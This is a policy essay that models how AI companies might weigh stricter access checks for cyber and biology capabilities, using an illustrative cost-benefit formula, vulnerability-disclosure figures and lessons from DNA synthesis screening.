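A stricter check keeps out more malicious applicants but also loses more legitimate ones. An AI company therefore has to decide how many legitimate users it would give up to keep out one more attacker. A simple formula gives the answer once the company has estimated five quantities:

- *m*, the share of applicants who are malicious
- *s*, the share of malicious applicants the check stops
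- *d*, the share of legitimate applicants the check refuses or puts off
- *B*, the average benefit of giving one legitimate user access
- *H*, the average harm of giving one malicious user access

The net value per applicant is:

(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)*B* − *m*(1 − *s*)*H*

The first term is the benefit from legitimate users who get in, and the second is the harm from malicious users who get in. "Applicants" here include everyone who would apply if the check were easy, because otherwise the calculation would leave out the people the check deters.

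*B* and *H* measure only the difference that approval makes, because a refused defender still has the ordinary model and a refused attacker may still attack with other tools. *H* is also an average across malicious users, including those who fail or get caught. If one in ten causes $10 million of extra damage and the others cause none, *H* is $1 million.

### Fifteen attackers or 3,480 defenders

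Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants are malicious. A light check, such as a photo ID and a short form, stops 60% of the malicious applicants and loses 5% of the legitimate ones. A heavy check, with proof of past work and strict security conditions, stops 90% of the malicious applicants and loses 40% of the legitimate ones. These inputs are illustrative, since no AI company has published the real ones.

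| Policy | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users admitted | Best policy when *H* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 50 | 9,950 | Below 17*B* |
| Light check | 20 | 9,453 | 17*B* to 232*B* |
| Heavy check | 5 | 5,970 | 232*B* to 1,194*B* |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | Above 1,194*B* |

The heavy check keeps out 15 more attackers than the light one but loses about 3,480 more legitimate users. It is better only if the harm from one attacker exceeds the benefit from about 232 legitimate users. If access is worth $5,000 to a typical legitimate user, the heavy check is better when a typical malicious user would cause more than about $1.16 million of extra damage.

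The heavy check also has an upper limit. It still admits five attackers, so if *H* is above 1,194*B*, the harm they do outweighs the benefit from all 5,970 legitimate users. More dangerous capabilities justify stricter checks up to that limit, but above it the company should keep the capability closed until it has a better check.

The share of applicants who are malicious matters more than any other input except *H* and *B*. With 5 malicious applicants in 10,000 instead of 50, the heavy check is worth using only when *H* exceeds about 2,330*B*. With 500, it is worth using once *H* exceeds about 22*B*. A company can estimate the share from the fake applications it catches. If it catches 30 and believes its check stops 60% of fake applications, it probably received about 50.

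The formula leaves out reviewers' pay and the hours that approved users spend on compliance. Both are usually larger under a heavy check, so the real threshold is somewhat above 232*B*.

### A different check for each tier

Different capabilities need different checks because *H* rises much faster than *B* from one tier to the next. Help with malware analysis is useful to defenders but worth little to criminals, while a model that can attack a power grid could do enormous damage if misused.

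The next table keeps the same 10,000 applicants and adds a very strict check that stops 99% of the malicious ones and loses 60% of the legitimate ones. The values of *H* are again illustrative, and each result is the total net value in units of *B*.

| Policy | Defensive work, *H* = 50*B* | Penetration testing, *H* = 300*B* | Attacks on critical infrastructure, *H* = 5,000*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 7,450 | −5,050 | −240,050 |
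| Light check | 8,453 | 3,453 | −90,548 |
| Heavy check | 5,720 | 4,470 | −19,030 |
| Very strict check | 3,955 | 3,830 | 1,480 |

On these numbers, each tier needs a different check. A company that used the heavy check for defensive work would lose about a third of the value it could have had. For penetration testing (the middle column), the light, heavy and very strict checks give fairly similar results, so a company wouldn't lose much by choosing the wrong one of the three.

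The opposite is true of the highest tier. If the very strict check stopped 98% of malicious applicants instead of 99%, the result would fall from 1,480 to −1,020. A company that can't measure that rate to within one percentage point wouldn't know whether this tier did more good than harm.

A strict check also does less harm to the people it turns away if they can still get a lower tier of access, as they can at Anthropic. If Defense Access gives a wrongly refused tester 70% of the benefit, she loses 30% of *B*, and the threshold for the heavy check falls from 232*B* to about 70*B*. The lower threshold holds only if attackers gain almost nothing from the lower tier, which is one reason to keep exploit writing out of it.

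### When attackers have an open-weight model

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly half a year on cyber tasks, so a refused attacker can increasingly get similar help elsewhere. The calculation should then count only the harm that the closed model adds. Suppose *H* was 300*B* for penetration testing and a new open-weight model lets attackers do 90% of that harm anyway. The added harm is 30*B*, and the light check becomes much better than the heavy one, with a total of about 8,850*B* against 5,820*B*. If the open model lets attackers do 99% of the harm, the added harm is 3*B* and the company should serve everyone.

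Defenders can download the open model too. If it gives them 90% of the benefit, *B* shrinks as much as *H*, the ratio returns to 300, and the heavy check is best again. But its advantage is then only a tenth of what it was, and the cost of running the check could easily exceed that. *B* and *H* probably won't shrink equally, because many firms can't run a large model themselves or won't put clients' secrets into an unfamiliar one, and criminals have fewer such worries.

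The same reasoning applies to biology, where open tools are common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found 23% of the highest-performing AI biology tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A strict check on a closed tool that only matches one of these open tools would burden biologists and prevent very little misuse.

### What a defender's access is worth

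The best public evidence on *B* comes from Anthropic's use of Claude to search open-source software for flaws as part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
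| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a much lower count from the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. This makes 629 the better measure of benefit.

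The 12% will probably rise, because fixes take time and Anthropic added almost two-thirds of the ledger's entries after September 8. But the pace of fixes doesn't seem to be picking up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of entries marked as fixed rose by only 15 in the two months to November, while the number of duplicates rose by 1,668. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it some reason to criticize a rival source, but the figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

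Many reports also turn out to be wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 reports, of which they had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the usual outside review, often at the maintainers' request, so the curl results may reflect the quality of unreviewed reports more than that of reviewed ones.

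The main obstacle is people's time. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a Linux Foundation project, notes that the people who check reports and write fixes for open-source software are mostly unpaid volunteers. Published flaws have more than doubled this year. If these volunteers already have thousands of unfixed flaws, another approved user who only finds flaws adds little, far less than one who can also fix them.

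Companies that search their own products seem to benefit more from access. Anthropic's first Glasswing update reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic presumably picked its best examples, so they show the possible benefit of access rather than the typical one. Cornelißen's own scanning project checks every flaw and supplies proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and self-reported, but it suggests that careful reporting can make access more valuable.

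*B* should exclude any security benefit that defenders could get from AI with an ordinary account. In April, OpenAI said that its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. If a defender could have made those fixes with an ordinary account, approval added nothing. The benefit of approval depends on how much the ordinary model refuses. Campbell and colleagues tested three models on the same student defenders, and the models refused between 6.6% and 19.5% of requests. Approval could therefore unlock about three times as many requests for a user of the strictest model as for a user of the least strict.

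The value of *B* also depends on which legitimate users a check loses. A heavy check may mostly put off people who would rarely have used their access, like many of the doctors who could newly prescribe buprenorphine after the X-waiver ended. If losing each of them forfeits only a fifth of the average benefit, the threshold falls from 232*B* to about 46*B*. But a heavy check may also put off volunteer maintainers, who can fix flaws and have no compliance staff, and losing them would raise the threshold. A company can find out which kind of user it is losing by asking applicants whether they maintain the software they plan to test.

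### How many attackers a check stops

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have been checking customers for longer than AI companies have, and their record is not encouraging. They commonly screen orders for dangerous sequences and customers for suitability. The University of Nebraska Medical Center describes a test in which MIT researchers ordered and received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and the toxin ricin. The researchers concluded that nearly all the screening in use in October 2023 failed to reject "lightly disguised orders".

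On that evidence, *s* could be close to zero against a skilled applicant. But the test is better evidence about filters than about identity checks. If a supplier looks closely at a customer only after a sequence is flagged, a customer who successfully disguises the sequence avoids that scrutiny. An AI company that checks every applicant before unlocking a capability doesn't have this weakness. The MIT researchers also had expertise that many criminals lack.

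The Scientist's opinion article *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* says that in customer checks, deciding whether someone has a legitimate reason to want a dangerous sequence can come down to subjective judgment. If so, two reviewers at the same company could have quite different values of *s*. This is a reason to ask for the kind of specific evidence that Anthropic requests from testing firms.

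The evidence on *d* from DNA screening is more encouraging. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) tested an automated filter on real orders for more than 150,000 pieces of DNA. Over 99% passed, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be denied at first. Approved scientists can attach a digital token that lifts the denial for the hazards it lists. An AI company could copy both the precise filter, which spares most honest customers a check, and the token limited to named hazards, which reduces what a dishonest customer can get.

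To measure *s* directly, a company has to send itself fake applicants. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) plans a similar test of DNA suppliers. Its project, *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, will submit test orders with invented customer profiles through the suppliers' normal ordering systems. An AI company could hire security testers to apply with false companies, borrowed credentials and plausible websites.

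The test has to be fairly large. If a company stops 12 of 20 fake applicants, its estimate of *s* is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If it stops 18 of 20, the interval runs from 68% to 99%. The two intervals overlap, so 20 attempts aren't enough to reliably distinguish this section's light check from its heavy one. With 100 attempts each and the same shares stopped, the intervals would be about 50% to 70% and 82% to 95%.

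### If one approval could cause a catastrophe

A single attacker could shut down a country's hospitals, so some readers may object to using averages. Taken literally, that objection would mean refusing everyone, because even the very strict check admits some malicious users, and no benefit to ordinary users can outweigh *H* if it has no upper limit. The objection also ignores the chance that an approved defender prevents the same catastrophe, which would belong in *B*.

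We can include a large but finite catastrophe in the formula by multiplying its size by its probability. Suppose the catastrophe would be 10 million times as bad as *B* is good. If one malicious user in 10,000 would cause it, the catastrophe adds 1,000*B* to *H*, which is enough by itself to require at least the heavy check. If one in 100,000 would, it adds 100*B*, and the light check may be enough. Nobody can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, so we can't use the formula to decide how strict the check should be for the most dangerous capabilities.

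A company can instead limit the chance of admitting any attacker. With 50 malicious applicants, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.5% under the heavy check and about 39% under the very strict check. To keep that chance below 5%, a check would have to stop 99.9% of malicious applicants, which no company has shown it can do.

Admitting fewer organizations works better. When Anthropic first released Mythos Preview, it admitted only about 40, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). If each had the same 0.5% chance of being malicious as the applicants in the example, the chance of admitting at least one malicious organization would be 18% with no check and 2% with a heavy one. The true risk was probably lower, because Anthropic chose well-known companies.

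Restricting the number of licensed users limits total harm but also gives up most of the benefit. It therefore suits capabilities with a catastrophic worst case and few legitimate users, and would suit malware analysis poorly.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can also learn to fake the evidence that the heavy check requires. If it then stops 70% of them instead of 90%, it keeps out only five more attackers than the light check. The loss of legitimate users stays the same, so the threshold triples to about 700*B*. A company should therefore repeat its tests with fake applicants and drop any requirement that has stopped working, because honest users still have to meet it.

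Repeated applications, which Anthropic allows, have the opposite effect. If attempts were independent, a light check that stops 60% of attackers each time would stop only 22% of those who try three times, while the heavy check would still stop 73%. The heavy check would keep out about 26 more attackers than the light one, and if refused legitimate users didn't reapply, the threshold would fall to about 136*B*. In practice, a company can keep records of earlier applications, and comparing each new application with the applicant's previous one is an easy way to protect a light check without making it harder for honest newcomers.

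Attackers can also go to whichever company checks least, so a strict check at one company does little good if a rival with an equally capable model has a weak one. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that partial coverage can work if attackers don't know which suppliers screen. AI companies can't count on that uncertainty because they publish their entry requirements.

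Some attackers will steal an approved account instead of applying. No application check stops them, but account security and monitoring can. Suppose monitoring catches misuse early enough to prevent half the harm and drives away 2% of the users whom the light check admits. It then prevents as much harm as keeping out 10 attackers and loses about 190 legitimate users, or 19 for each attacker's worth of harm prevented, compared with 232 for the heavy check. Unless monitoring is much less effective or much more unpopular than this, a company should improve it before making the application harder.
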